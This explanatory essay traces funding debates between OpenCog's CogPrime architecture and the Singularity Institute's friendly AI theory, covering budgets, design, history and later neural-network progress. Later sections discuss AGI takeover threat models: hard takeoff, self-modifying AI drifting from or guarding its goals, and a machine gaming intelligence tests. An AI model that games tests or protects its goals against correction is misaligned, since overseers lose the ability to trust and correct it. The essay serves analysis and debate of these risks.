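# Funding priorities among AGI research approaches: how advocates argue over what to pay for first

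## Two projects, one aim and the question of where to give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can, not just one narrow task such as playing chess or filtering mail. People who want AGI to turn out well have long disagreed about which research to fund first. The disagreement is clearest from about 2008 to 2012, when two small groups with much the same hopes appealed to donors. One was building OpenCog, an open-source program that its founders expected to grow into an AGI. The other, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted to learn how to make such a machine safe before anyone built it.

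In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who was collecting researchers' opinions on the risks of AI, asked OpenCog's co-founder Ben Goertzel which charity he would choose if he had to give away $100,000. Goertzel chose OpenCog. In his full reply, which Kruel published in *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, he wrote that he knew very clearly that OpenCog could make great use of $100,000, but that this did not mean it should get all of everybody's funding. If he had $100 million to give, he would first have to study which other charities were most deserving. The exchange probably dates from the spring of that year, because a commenter who had downloaded OpenCog's code in November 2009 said he had done so a year and a half earlier.

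For the $100,000, Goertzel relied on what he already knew, which was that his own project had work waiting for money. He did not rank OpenCog above any rival, and in his remark about $100 million he more or less conceded that he had not made the comparison. This is a sensible way to place a gift when studying every alternative would take a lot of time, but it is a weak basis for advising somebody else, as LessWrong readers told Kruel as soon as he posted the reply there. Still, $100,000 was a serious amount for groups of this size. It was the target of the Singularity Institute's entire end-of-year appeal for 2011, and Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, asked readers to help close the gap.

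### What each organisation was in 2011

OpenCog, which started in 2008, was an attempt at a cognitive architecture, a software design for a whole mind in which separate parts for memory, reasoning, learning and attention work together. The project's wiki page, *The Open Cognition Project*, gave its long-term goal as speeding up the development of beneficial AGI, and included tools and protocols for AGI safety in that goal. Goertzel (2011) was blunter in a March interview, saying that OpenCog "aims to make a superhuman thinking machine".

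OpenCog had few resources for its ambition. In October 2010, Goertzel reported in his blog post *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that the project had lined up money for a handful of people to work full time over the next couple of years. He also had many commitments besides OpenCog. The introduction to a June 2011 interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), lists him as chief executive of two companies, technology chief of a drug developer, engineering director of a media firm and research professor at Xiamen University in China.

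The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its cause was friendly AI, a term its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people and stay so as it improves itself. Self-improvement causes most of the difficulty. A program that can rewrite its own code can also change its goals, on purpose or by mistake, and the changed version then writes the next one, so good initial goals guarantee little about the goals many versions later. Yudkowsky looked for a mathematical solution. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes his work as developing a decision theory (a formal account of how an agent should choose) for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code.

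Much of what the Institute did in 2011 was either preparation for that work or unrelated to it. According to staff notes from February, put online by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality and planning to attend an AGI conference at Google. He hoped to make connections there that he would need to assemble a friendly AI team "down the line". The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology, and held rationality training camps. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern and soon became executive director, recalls in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that one of his first projects was writing the Institute's first strategic plan, on which he spent over a hundred hours with the staff.

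In 2011, a donor who preferred theory would have been funding an institute that had not yet assembled its friendly AI team, and one who preferred OpenCog would have been funding a few programmers whose leader held several other jobs. Either donation would have bought a chance at the research more than the research itself, which is one reason advocates on each side argued more from what their group might do than from what it had done.

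### What both sides believed

In January 2012 Muehlhauser began a written debate with Goertzel by setting down what the two of them had in common. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, listed six points:

- Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology could prevent it.
- People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
- Humanity is on a risky course whatever happens with AI, because its technologies are powerful enough to destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to stop technical progress of their own accord.
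- AGI will probably arrive this century.
- AGI will transform the world completely. It could destroy humanity or, if people handle it wisely, be the best thing that ever happens to them.
- A good outcome will take careful effort.

Muehlhauser wrote only that he and Goertzel "seem to agree" on these points, and Goertzel's reply discussed other matters without endorsing them. It still seems safe to attribute most of them to Goertzel. In October 2010 he had published an essay on his differences with the Institute, which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wrote there that humanity was on a risky course altogether, that it would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and that AGI could in the worst case wipe out the human race. Muehlhauser's third point is close enough to this wording that he may well have been drawing on the essay.

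If AGI is coming whatever donors do, a donor who worries about it cannot make the world safe just by withholding money. He can still hope to influence which research is furthest along when AGI arrives. Goertzel and the Institute both reasoned from roughly this position, which explains how people who thought AGI might kill everyone could argue over which AGI-related project to fund.

On a closer reading, there seems to be less agreement on the last two points. Muehlhauser worded the fifth to allow for either a slow takeoff or a "hard" one, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far greater ability too fast for people to correct mistakes. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but would not put odds on it, and he expected the progress leading up to it to be fairly gradual. He also took careful effort to mean building early systems in the open and studying how they behave, whereas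 the Institute's researchers took it to mean having a safe design first. People who agree on the need for care could therefore still fund opposing approaches.

Even so, the two camps were closer to each other than to most of the field. Kruel later interviewed 37 AI experts, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* summarises what they said. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median expert put a 10 percent chance on human-level AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070, which is consistent with "this century". But most respondents apparently found it implausible that such AI would lead to human extinction. Goertzel was willing to call AGI an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity, so he agreed with the Institute on a point that many of his colleagues did not accept.

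Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel differed more fundamentally, in how they reasoned about anything. His standard was logic, probability theory and decision theory, corrected for what psychologists know about human error, and he said he would build an AI to approximate that ideal as far as a computer can. Goertzel answered that the proofs behind the ideal assume far more computing power than any real mind has. One proof, for example, requires that every route to a conclusion yield the same estimate of its truth, and a mind with limited resources cannot check every route. Muehlhauser replied that an ideal can guide a finite mind that only approximates it. Goertzel did use probability in OpenCog, through a system he invented, but only as one method among several. Someone with Muehlhauser's view would understandably expect theory to be useful early, while someone with Goertzel's would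 want to see a working system.

### The joint funding of 2008 and the split

Four years before that debate, the two groups were sponsoring the same project, OpenCog. In January 2008, according to OpenCog's wiki, the Institute funded a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. The other founding sponsor was Goertzel's company Novamente, and OpenCog's first code came from there. *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from UMBC's ebiquity research group, describes Novamente as making intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds. The wiki lists the Institute as a major contributor of funding and Novamente as a major contributor of personnel and other resources.

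Google also supported OpenCog that summer, paying eleven students to work on it and a sister project in biology. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that one of them worked with Pitt to move a probabilistic reasoning system from a proprietary codebase into OpenCog. The Institute's money was therefore helping to open up private software. In October, thirty people came to an OpenCog developers' meeting at the Computer History Museum in California. The wiki attributes the turnout partly to interest from the Institute's Singularity Summit.

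Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute during this period. In the IEET essay, he says he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing, which he considered ordinary for a small, start-up sort of organisation. The relationship "diminished substantially", in his words, when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title, which no longer described his work. He seemed to hold no grudge. He called the early support instrumental in getting OpenCog started, continued to serve with Vassar on the board of another organisation, and stayed on as an adviser to the Institute, a post he still listed in June 2011.

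Yudkowsky remembered the arrangement less warmly. When a commenter on LessWrong described Goertzel as a former researcher at the Institute, Yudkowsky objected that Goertzel had never drawn a salary there and had long opposed its ideas. He said the connection was only that Emerson had at one point thought it a good idea to fund one of Goertzel's projects. Others pointed out that "Director of Research" was a strange title for such a person, and Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part. He had also complained that the arrangement failed to win over sceptics. People had told the Institute that they would not support an organisation that wrote no code or whose main thinker lacked academic credentials. It then had OpenCog and a professor as research director, but in his view little changed.

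The two men hardly differ on the facts. Both treat the title as carrying little authority, and Goertzel nowhere claims to have drawn a salary. But Yudkowsky's version makes OpenCog sound more marginal to the Institute than it appeared in public at the time. Google's listing for its student programme the following year, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), states that the Institute organised its applied research under OpenCog, and presents OpenCog as software for developing "safe and beneficial" AGI. Someone reading that page in 2009 would have thought that building an AGI was part of the Institute's own programme. Yudkowsky's comments suggest that at least one of the Institute's researchers never saw it that way.

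Neither account mentions a test that OpenCog failed, or a finding in friendly AI theory that made OpenCog look like a poor use of money. New leaders came in with different priorities, and the funding changed to match. The split is therefore poor evidence about which research was the better investment, though people on both sides have been tempted to use it that way. Some contact continued after the split. By 2011 Pitt was working on OpenCog in Hong Kong, and a developer who replied to Kruel's post reported adding a consultation with the Institute to the later stages of OpenCog's roadmap, to improve the odds that the system would stay friendly once it could improve itself.

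### Four answers for a donor

People have given four main answers to Kruel's question. Supporters of OpenCog would pay for a cognitive architecture first, because they expect that building and studying early artificial minds will teach people how to make such minds behave well. Supporters of the Singularity Institute would pay for friendly AI theory first, because they believe an advanced AGI without a design proved safe would very probably end humanity. Goertzel called this claim the "Scary Idea". Some would divide the money among several competing teams, since nobody can tell in advance which approach will work. Others would give to no project until it has better results. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) took a similar position. It saw enormous risks and benefits in AI but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

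## The case for funding a cognitive architecture first

Goertzel believed that he had a workable design for a human-level AI, which he called CogPrime, and that he mainly lacked the money to build it. He and his colleagues were implementing it in OpenCog, a software framework that could also support quite different designs. In October 2010 he wrote that he had been refining CogPrime since about 1996 and that perhaps 40 percent of it existed as code, depending on how one measured. Several research problems the size of a doctoral thesis remained unsolved. The following June, in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he guessed that following the plan for a decade or so would be enough, though he added that he could be wrong.

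A donor had to judge whether the design was likely to work and whether AGI should come sooner. The money would mostly buy speed, since Goertzel expected to continue without it, only more slowly and erratically.

### How CogPrime would work

In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) argued that decades of AI research had not produced general intelligence because nobody had found a single algorithm that could produce it, and those who combined several had not made them work together closely enough. He argued that the parts of the brain evolved together and fit one another much as the organs of a body do. CogPrime therefore combines several existing kinds of algorithm, which all work on one shared store of knowledge.

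The store, known as the AtomSpace, is a network of nodes and links. A node may stand for a concept, a word, a number or an object, and a link records a relation. Links can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the network can hold statements about other statements. To record that cats eat mice, for instance, the system links the relation "eat" to an ordered list containing "cat" and "mouse". Another of Goertzel's examples records that he is incompetent in the context of golf. Nodes and links, which the project calls Atoms, also carry numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true or its current importance.

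Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the part that reasons about facts. It draws conclusions from uncertain premises, working either forward from the system's existing knowledge or backward from a question. If Ben picks up red balls more often than blue ones, PLN should infer that he will probably prefer a red block to a blue one.

MOSES learns procedures, such as how to make an arm out of blocks. It keeps a population of small programs, scores each one by how well it does the job and how short it is, and uses the best to produce the next generation.

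ECAN manages attention by using an internal currency to divide up the computer's effort. Each Atom holds some currency for short-term importance and some for long-term importance. The Atoms with the most short-term currency form a small "attentional focus", where most of the reasoning happens. When something turns out well, the Atoms that helped bring it about receive more currency.

Goertzel also planned for pattern mining, which looks for recurring combinations, and for an internal simulator in which the system could try things out. To handle sight and touch, he suggested attaching DeSTIN, which used deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Such networks thus had a fairly small, peripheral role in the design.

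Goertzel openly acknowledged that PLN and MOSES share a weakness. The number of possible inferences or programs grows exponentially with their length. If a reasoner has ten options at each step, there are a hundred billion billion possible twenty-step chains, and no computer can try more than a tiny share of them.

The combination is supposed to get round this problem through what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines this as a dynamic in which several processes controlling the same system help one another past their bottlenecks. Suppose that PLN is building a chain of reasoning and reaches a concept, but has too little information about it to decide whether to go on. The system can then run MOSES on known examples of the concept to find out what they have in common, which may reveal that the concept resembles another one. With the second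 concept substituted for the first, the chain may match a pattern that the pattern miner has found in earlier reasoning, either a productive one or a dead end. PLN can also help MOSES start on a new problem, using analogy to work out which programs from older problems are worth trying.

Everything else in CogPrime depends on this mutual help. Without it, Goertzel wrote, the processes would succumb to the explosion. Yet he described his reasons for expecting it as "essentially qualitative". He and his colleagues had proved no theorems about the synergies and had observed them only in simple cases. The 2017 paper restates the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. This makes the claim more exact but doesn't show that the effect is large enough to prevent the explosion.

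Some reason for optimism comes from what the processes have in common. All of them look for patterns, and Goertzel defines a pattern in a thing as a simpler representation of it. Let X be the thing, P the candidate pattern, c the size of each on some measure such as length in bits, and d the distance between X and whatever P produces. The strength of the pattern is then

(1 − d / c(X)) × (c(X) − c(P)) / c(X)

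with negative values counting as zero. A 200-bit program that reproduces a 1,000-bit image exactly scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If its output is off by a distance of 100, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. PLN favours short proofs, MOSES favours short programs and the pattern miner looks for compact descriptions, so whatever one of them finds is at least the sort of thing that another could use. Whether it would be useful enough to tame the explosion was a question that only a working system could settle.

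### One request, followed through the design

Goertzel finished drafting his book on CogPrime in October 2010. Its last chapter describes how a completed system would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." The 2012 overview gives a shorter version in which a preschool teacher asks a robot or a character in a virtual world to build something she has not seen before out of blocks.

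Pleasing the teacher is one of the system's built-in goals. Once the system has interpreted the sentence, that goal receives a lot of attention currency because the system now has a clear way to fulfil it. Some of the currency passes to the more specific goal of building a structure that this teacher will find new and appealing. Memories of earlier block-building also gain importance. PLN supplies rules about which actions tend to serve the goal, and past experience favours trying a few structures in the internal simulator before touching the real blocks.

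The system has also learned, from records of its own activity, that newly formed concepts often surprise people, so it gives more currency to the process that blends existing concepts. This process produces many combinations, including "car man", and the system discards most of them or stores them for later. Attention then spreads from "car man" to the system's knowledge of cars and people. If the figure needs an arm and the system has no procedure for making one, MOSES tries to evolve it. PLN predicts how a structure will behave, for example that a tall, thin one may well fall over. It also uses the teacher's past reactions to predict whether she will like the structure. After a few failures, the robot finishes a figure with four wheels, a chassis, a torso, arms and a head, and asks the teacher whether she likes it. She says it is beautiful and asks what it is. The system works out what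 "it" refers to and answers that it is a car man.

Goertzel presents this as a thought experiment about a finished system. It shows how the parts could cooperate on something that a small child does easily. Its weakness is that it assumes the blending process will find a promising pair among thousands of concepts and the attention system will pick that pair out from the useless ones. Finding and selecting the pair is the same search problem that synergy is supposed to solve.

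Goertzel chose the preschool setting because childhood leads to human-level intelligence in people, so he thought it a sensible path for a machine to follow. Psychologists also already had tests for measuring progress along it. He listed fourteen areas of competence, including perception, memory, social interaction and counting. He thought a system that did well in about half of them would have made very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90 percent would be "almost there".

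He also set out fourteen claims that a reader should accept before accepting the design. Some are broad, such as the claim that a mind needs different methods for different kinds of memory, and others concern a single component. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all fourteen are true is only about 23 percent. That figure is probably too low, because many of the claims say only that a method is one good way of doing something, and a better method could replace it. Still, the calculation is a useful check on Goertzel's 2010 argument that the whole should work because all the parts very likely would.

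### What $25 million was supposed to buy

In October 2010 Goertzel worked out what it would cost to make reasonably fast progress. He wanted the smallest team that could do it:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI development | 10 |
| Infrastructure, to run OpenCog efficiently across many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual world | 5 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, head of documentation | 5 |
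| Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

The 33 people would cost about $4.3 million a year, at an average of $130,000 each including overheads. Hardware and a nice office brought this to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The figure assumed an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley, where Goertzel thought the project would need $35 million. Moving to a country such as Brazil or China would cut the total to about $13 million, and replacing more of the Americans with local staff would cut it to $10 million. He did not want to save money by hiring programmers fresh out of college. He thought at least half of the team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente's software, because newcomers would spend too long learning it.

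For this money, a donor would get an "AGI toddler" that researchers could teach, study and build on. Goertzel bet that it would take five years but said it might take three, or seven to eight. At $5 million a year, the total would be between $15 million and $40 million. The budget covers only the toddler. Goertzel thought that getting from there to a far more capable mind might not take very much longer, but he did not estimate the cost.

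Salaries made up 86 percent of the yearly cost. Goertzel estimated that an AI toddler would need several hundred ordinary four-processor machines, and that a couple of hundred would certainly be enough for the research. If the project turned out to need 5,000, he expected to raise the money easily once he had something impressive to show. He was relying on a design and on skilled people to implement it, with computing power as a minor expense.

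Goertzel had spoken to a number of people rich enough to fund the project. Many of them respected it, he wrote, and would have funded it if they had been confident that it would succeed, but he saw no easy way to convince them. An AI expert at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries off. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* gave a date of 2029, so an investor who believed it might wait until 2025 to start worrying about AGI. Goertzel's own 900-page book was too long for a donor to read, and his conference papers were too short for a serious evaluation. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. But he could not build it without the serious funding it was meant to attract.

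The design made this trap worse. If its power comes from its parts working together, a half-built system will show little of it. Goertzel himself said that 40 percent of a brain does not do 40 percent of what a brain does, and that Novamente's commercial projects had largely dictated which 40 percent came first. Weak results were therefore equally compatible with a sound design and an unsound one, which left a donor with little to go on except Goertzel's judgement. He did offer one check, writing that even if the toddler took eight years, there would be dramatic and clearly observable progress within three to five.

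### Why he was in a hurry

Most readers who commented on the budget wanted to discuss whether the project would destroy the world. Goertzel found this unfortunate and asked why there were fewer comments about the good AGI could do. He cited the philosopher Max More's frequent point that people have to weigh what they might lose by acting against what they might lose by not acting.

The most obvious harm from not acting is death. Around 55 million people were dying each year at the time. If the right technology could prevent involuntary death, as the Institute's supporters also believed, and if AGI was the quickest way to get it, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths.

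This argument justifies paying for speed only if haste adds very little risk. About 7 billion people were alive in 2010, and that year's deaths came to roughly 0.8 percent of humanity. In the most favourable case, extra funding brings AGI forward by a year and AGI then ends death at once. If the haste also raises the chance of human extinction by 0.8 percentage points, the expected gain and loss in lives are equal, even without counting future generations. Goertzel thought that haste added little risk. He did not deny the danger, but he considered the Institute's view of the odds a paranoid exaggeration for which he had seen no rigorous argument.

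Goertzel had another reason for haste, which would hold even if AGI cured nothing. He suspected that some other technology would ruin the human race unless people had help in watching over themselves. Nanotechnology and genetic engineering were among those he thought carried serious risks. The help would come from an "AGI Nanny", a beneficial and very powerful AGI that would guard against hostile AGIs and other dangerous inventions. On this view, waiting is also dangerous, because it gives other technologies more time to go wrong and people with worse intentions more time to build their own AGI. Goertzel counted his own circle among the "good guys", who had a chance to build it first. He did not expect friendly AI theory to be ready in time, because he saw no progress in it, whereas work on building AGI was at least advancing in small steps.

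One anonymous commenter fully agreed that humanity needed such a guardian, but still hoped that Goertzel would change his mind or fail. They disagreed about what building one would require. A machine strong enough to stop everyone else from making dangerous things has to keep good goals for as long as it has that strength, because nobody could easily overrule it. The Institute wanted to solve a similar problem in theory first. Goertzel proposed giving an early system some initial values, then teaching it, watching it and adapting. That seems reasonable for a toddler-level system, but the hard part is getting from there to a Nanny, and his budget didn't cover that step.

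### What OpenCog received and what it built

As far as the public record shows, nobody funded the 33-person team. Work on OpenCog had slowed between 2008 and 2009, as Goertzel conceded to a former contributor who complained that the project had too many philosophers and too little engineering. The Institute had stopped paying, and Novamente had fewer contracts on which it could use the software. Another programmer, commenting under Kruel's post in 2011, wrote that the open-source code would not run without parts that Novamente kept private. An OpenCog developer replied that he could find no trace of this person on the project's mailing lists, but did not address the complaint.

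The Hong Kong government later became an important source of money. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel lists private donations of $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015 to match government grants for applications of OpenCog. He had told the donor that private money had to cover a tenth of such a grant and that the government would pay the rest. At that ratio, the three grants came to about $1 million, a fifth of what Goertzel had wanted for a single year, though the total would be higher if there were other private donors.

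The donor was Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Goertzel says Epstein gave about $360,000 to Goertzel's research and related causes over some seventeen years, including $100,000 for a university fellowship in 2001 and roughly $50,000 towards the writing of the CogPrime book. Goertzel writes that about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008, but the yearly amounts he lists for that period add up to about $260,000. He says he believed Epstein's distorted story about the conviction and deeply regrets the connection. He also says he approached hundreds of possible funders over the decades, which supports his description of the trap.

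In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a platform on which AI programs offer their services over a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. That December it sold digital tokens, raising about $36 million according to press reports. This was more than the whole 2010 budget, though the two are not strictly comparable, because SingularityNET had to build a marketplace and the buyers were not funding a toddler-like AI. Even so, a shortage of money explains less about the years after 2017 than about the years before.

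The results were modest compared with the plan. In 2007 and 2008 an early variant of OpenCog controlled virtual dogs, which learned behaviours by imitation and reward, explored their world and responded to simple English. Goertzel admits they were not close to real dogs in intelligence. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to Nao humanoid robots, in what he calls an extremely simplistic way. In the June 2011 interview he explained that the robots cost $15,000 each and tended to fall down, so they stayed in a fenced-off part of the laboratory with a few toys. By 2012 the team was working on characters in a world like the one in Minecraft. The team wanted them to learn, for example, to build steps to a high object after watching another character do it.

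Parts of OpenCog also had commercial and scientific uses. PLN and a language parser generated biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers, and MOSES analysed genetic, financial and marketing data. These uses suggest that individual components were valuable, but they hardly test cognitive synergy, which needs many components working on one problem.

Goertzel had expected to publish the book in 2011, but it came out in March 2014. Its second volume is *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014), by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller. Other researchers seem to have taken little notice of the design. A peer-reviewed summary by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, has 15 citations in Scopus.

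OpenCog's own developers have given the harshest judgement of its original components. The project's GitHub page now lists PLN, the attention system and MOSES among its "fossils", experiments that were educational and fun but "turned out to be unworkable". The AtomSpace is still in use, and a version of MOSES adapted to it is among the immature but promising projects. The judgement applies to particular programs, and a better version of the same ideas might still work. But these three processes were supposed to help one another avoid a combinatorial explosion, and the people who maintained them gave up on all three.

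Goertzel now places his hopes in Hyperon, a rebuild of OpenCog that SingularityNET is developing. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents it as broad and complex enough to reach and surpass human-level AGI through a mixture of independent learning and human teaching. In August 2025, at the AGI research community's annual conference in Reykjavik, Goertzel presented *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025) as a "practical path" to beneficial AGI and to superintelligence. He is chief executive of both SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance. In a statement from the alliance, he reports two milestones, very fast and scalable versions of the AtomSpace and of MeTTa, a programming language for AGI, but says the framework still needs work. Both milestones are in infrastructure, roughly the work he wanted to give to five of his 33 people in 2010.

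### The comparison with scaled neural networks

While OpenCog was looking for money, other groups trained neural networks on more and more data and found that the networks became more capable as they grew. This went against Goertzel's view that no single known approach could produce general intelligence. He had given deep learning a supporting role in perception, but the systems that now lead the field rely mainly on a large neural network.

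The Remote Labor Index is one measure of how far this has gone. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, but no OpenCog system has come close to doing work of this kind.

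Some people in the industry think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the years, and pointed out that none is generally accepted. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without verbal instructions, so it has to infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. This is similar in aim to what Goertzel wanted from his block-building characters. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed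 fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

Models of this kind now also do some of the work that Goertzel reserved for human-level AGI. His 2012 overview listed an "Artificial Scientist Test", in which a machine writes and publishes original papers based on its own ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to AGI Society, OpenAI announced within days of Astra's release that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

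Goertzel does not accept that such models amount to AGI. *OpenCog Hyperon*, which gives the fullest statement of his side's objection, argues that general intelligence has many interdependent dimensions and that a design centred on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, is too simple to cover them. Hyperon therefore combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary learning, and aims at open-ended, autonomous agents. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he recalls devising a scheme for giving AIs adapted child IQ tests, and worrying even then that a knowledgeable system might game the test. He writes that modern models would pass it, "though they're not yet AGI".

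The 2012 overview had already raised that worry, expressing doubt that anyone could write an objective test of partial progress that a specialised system could not game. But the reply also weakens Goertzel's own plan for measuring OpenCog, which relied partly on tests of child intelligence. If passing them proves little about a neural network, it would prove little about an AGI toddler either. Goertzel held in 2012 that his team could judge its own progress because it knew its own approach. That may be true, but a donor does not have this knowledge.

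Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 may be better evidence for his side. Both tests used the same model and differed in whether its reasoning carried over from one step to the next. So the structure around a neural network, especially memory, can matter a great deal, as an advocate of cognitive architectures would expect. But the gain required far less structure than CogPrime has, and the network's makers supplied it themselves.

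Goertzel predicted in 2010 that the right demonstration would bring in money for OpenCog and many other AGI projects. He now writes that everyone is investing in AGI, and to that extent he was right. But the demonstration came from neural networks, on budgets far larger than $25 million and with computing power as a leading expense instead of a minor one. CogPrime was never tried on that scale, or even on the scale he asked for, so nobody can say what the 33 people would have built. Goertzel claimed that his approach could lead to AGI in about a decade on the computers of the time, though he never claimed it was the only path. A donor who backed it in 2010 on the strength of that claim would have chosen the slower approach.

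## The case for funding friendly AI theory first

Supporters of the Singularity Institute did not mainly worry that OpenCog would fail. They worried that it, or a project like it, would succeed before anyone knew how to give such a machine safe goals, and that this would very probably end humanity. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this "Scary Idea" anywhere, so in his essay for IEET he built one from conversations and from the material available online. The argument has four premises:

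1. Very few of the minds that could exist would be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it is very likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

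Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts its four premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the other three. He said that anyone who accepted all four should look for a provably safe design instead of building AGI or publishing theories of how to build it.

A donor needs a fifth premise, which is missing from Goertzel's list. Money for theory does good only if researchers can find the theory before somebody builds an AGI. If they can't, the other four premises are a reason to stop AGI rather than to fund a research institute.

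### Random minds and designed minds

Goertzel thought the Institute's people drew too much from the first premise. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture in a class he co-taught at Rutgers University. As he recalled in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds has effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society.

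He was right about this. Nearly all ways of bolting metal together produce something that cannot fly, but that is no reason to expect planes from an aircraft factory to crash. The premise does support the weaker claim that intelligence alone does not make an AI friendly, so its friendliness has to come from something else.

Goertzel found it very unlikely that a highly intelligent system would end up with a goal as stupid as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought that a machine that already had this goal would not decide to change it, for reasons he took from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A machine judges any change to itself by the goals it has at the time, and this one would expect fewer Mickey Mouse images if it gave up the goal.

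Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, also argued over Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel didn't care what was possible in principle. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in practice a mind's level of intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others. Bostrom had written that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. Goertzel expected such a machine to lose interest in pi and take up something he considered less idiotic. A LessWrong reader objected that plenty of intelligent people already devote themselves to pi, proving theorems about it and building computers to calculate it.

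Goertzel did suggest a mechanism, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for it. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so any real mind will run partly on other processes, and its goals may drift. This also poses a problem for OpenCog, because friendly goals could drift just as stupid ones could, and he had only an intuition that they would drift towards something people like. In *Superintelligence*, a review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's 2014 book, Goertzel (2015) tended to agree that a human-level AGI with friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably stop pursuing those goals eventually. He still did not expect the change to wipe out humanity.

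### Why nearly right might not be good enough

*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky now online at Read the Sequences, defends the second premise. He asked readers to imagine a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries, and so spend eternity feeling that it had made them. Yudkowsky considers both futures almost worthless, even though each mind has most of what people care about. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission would be ruinous, but not that this is true of every value.

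Adding more conditions to a goal does not obviously help. *Value is complex and fragile* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about an "Outcome Pump", a machine that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. A man wants his mother out of a burning building. If he specifies only that she should be far from it, the machine could cause an explosion that throws her body down the street. He can add that she must be alive, and then unhurt, but he cannot know in advance which of his values will matter in the next case.

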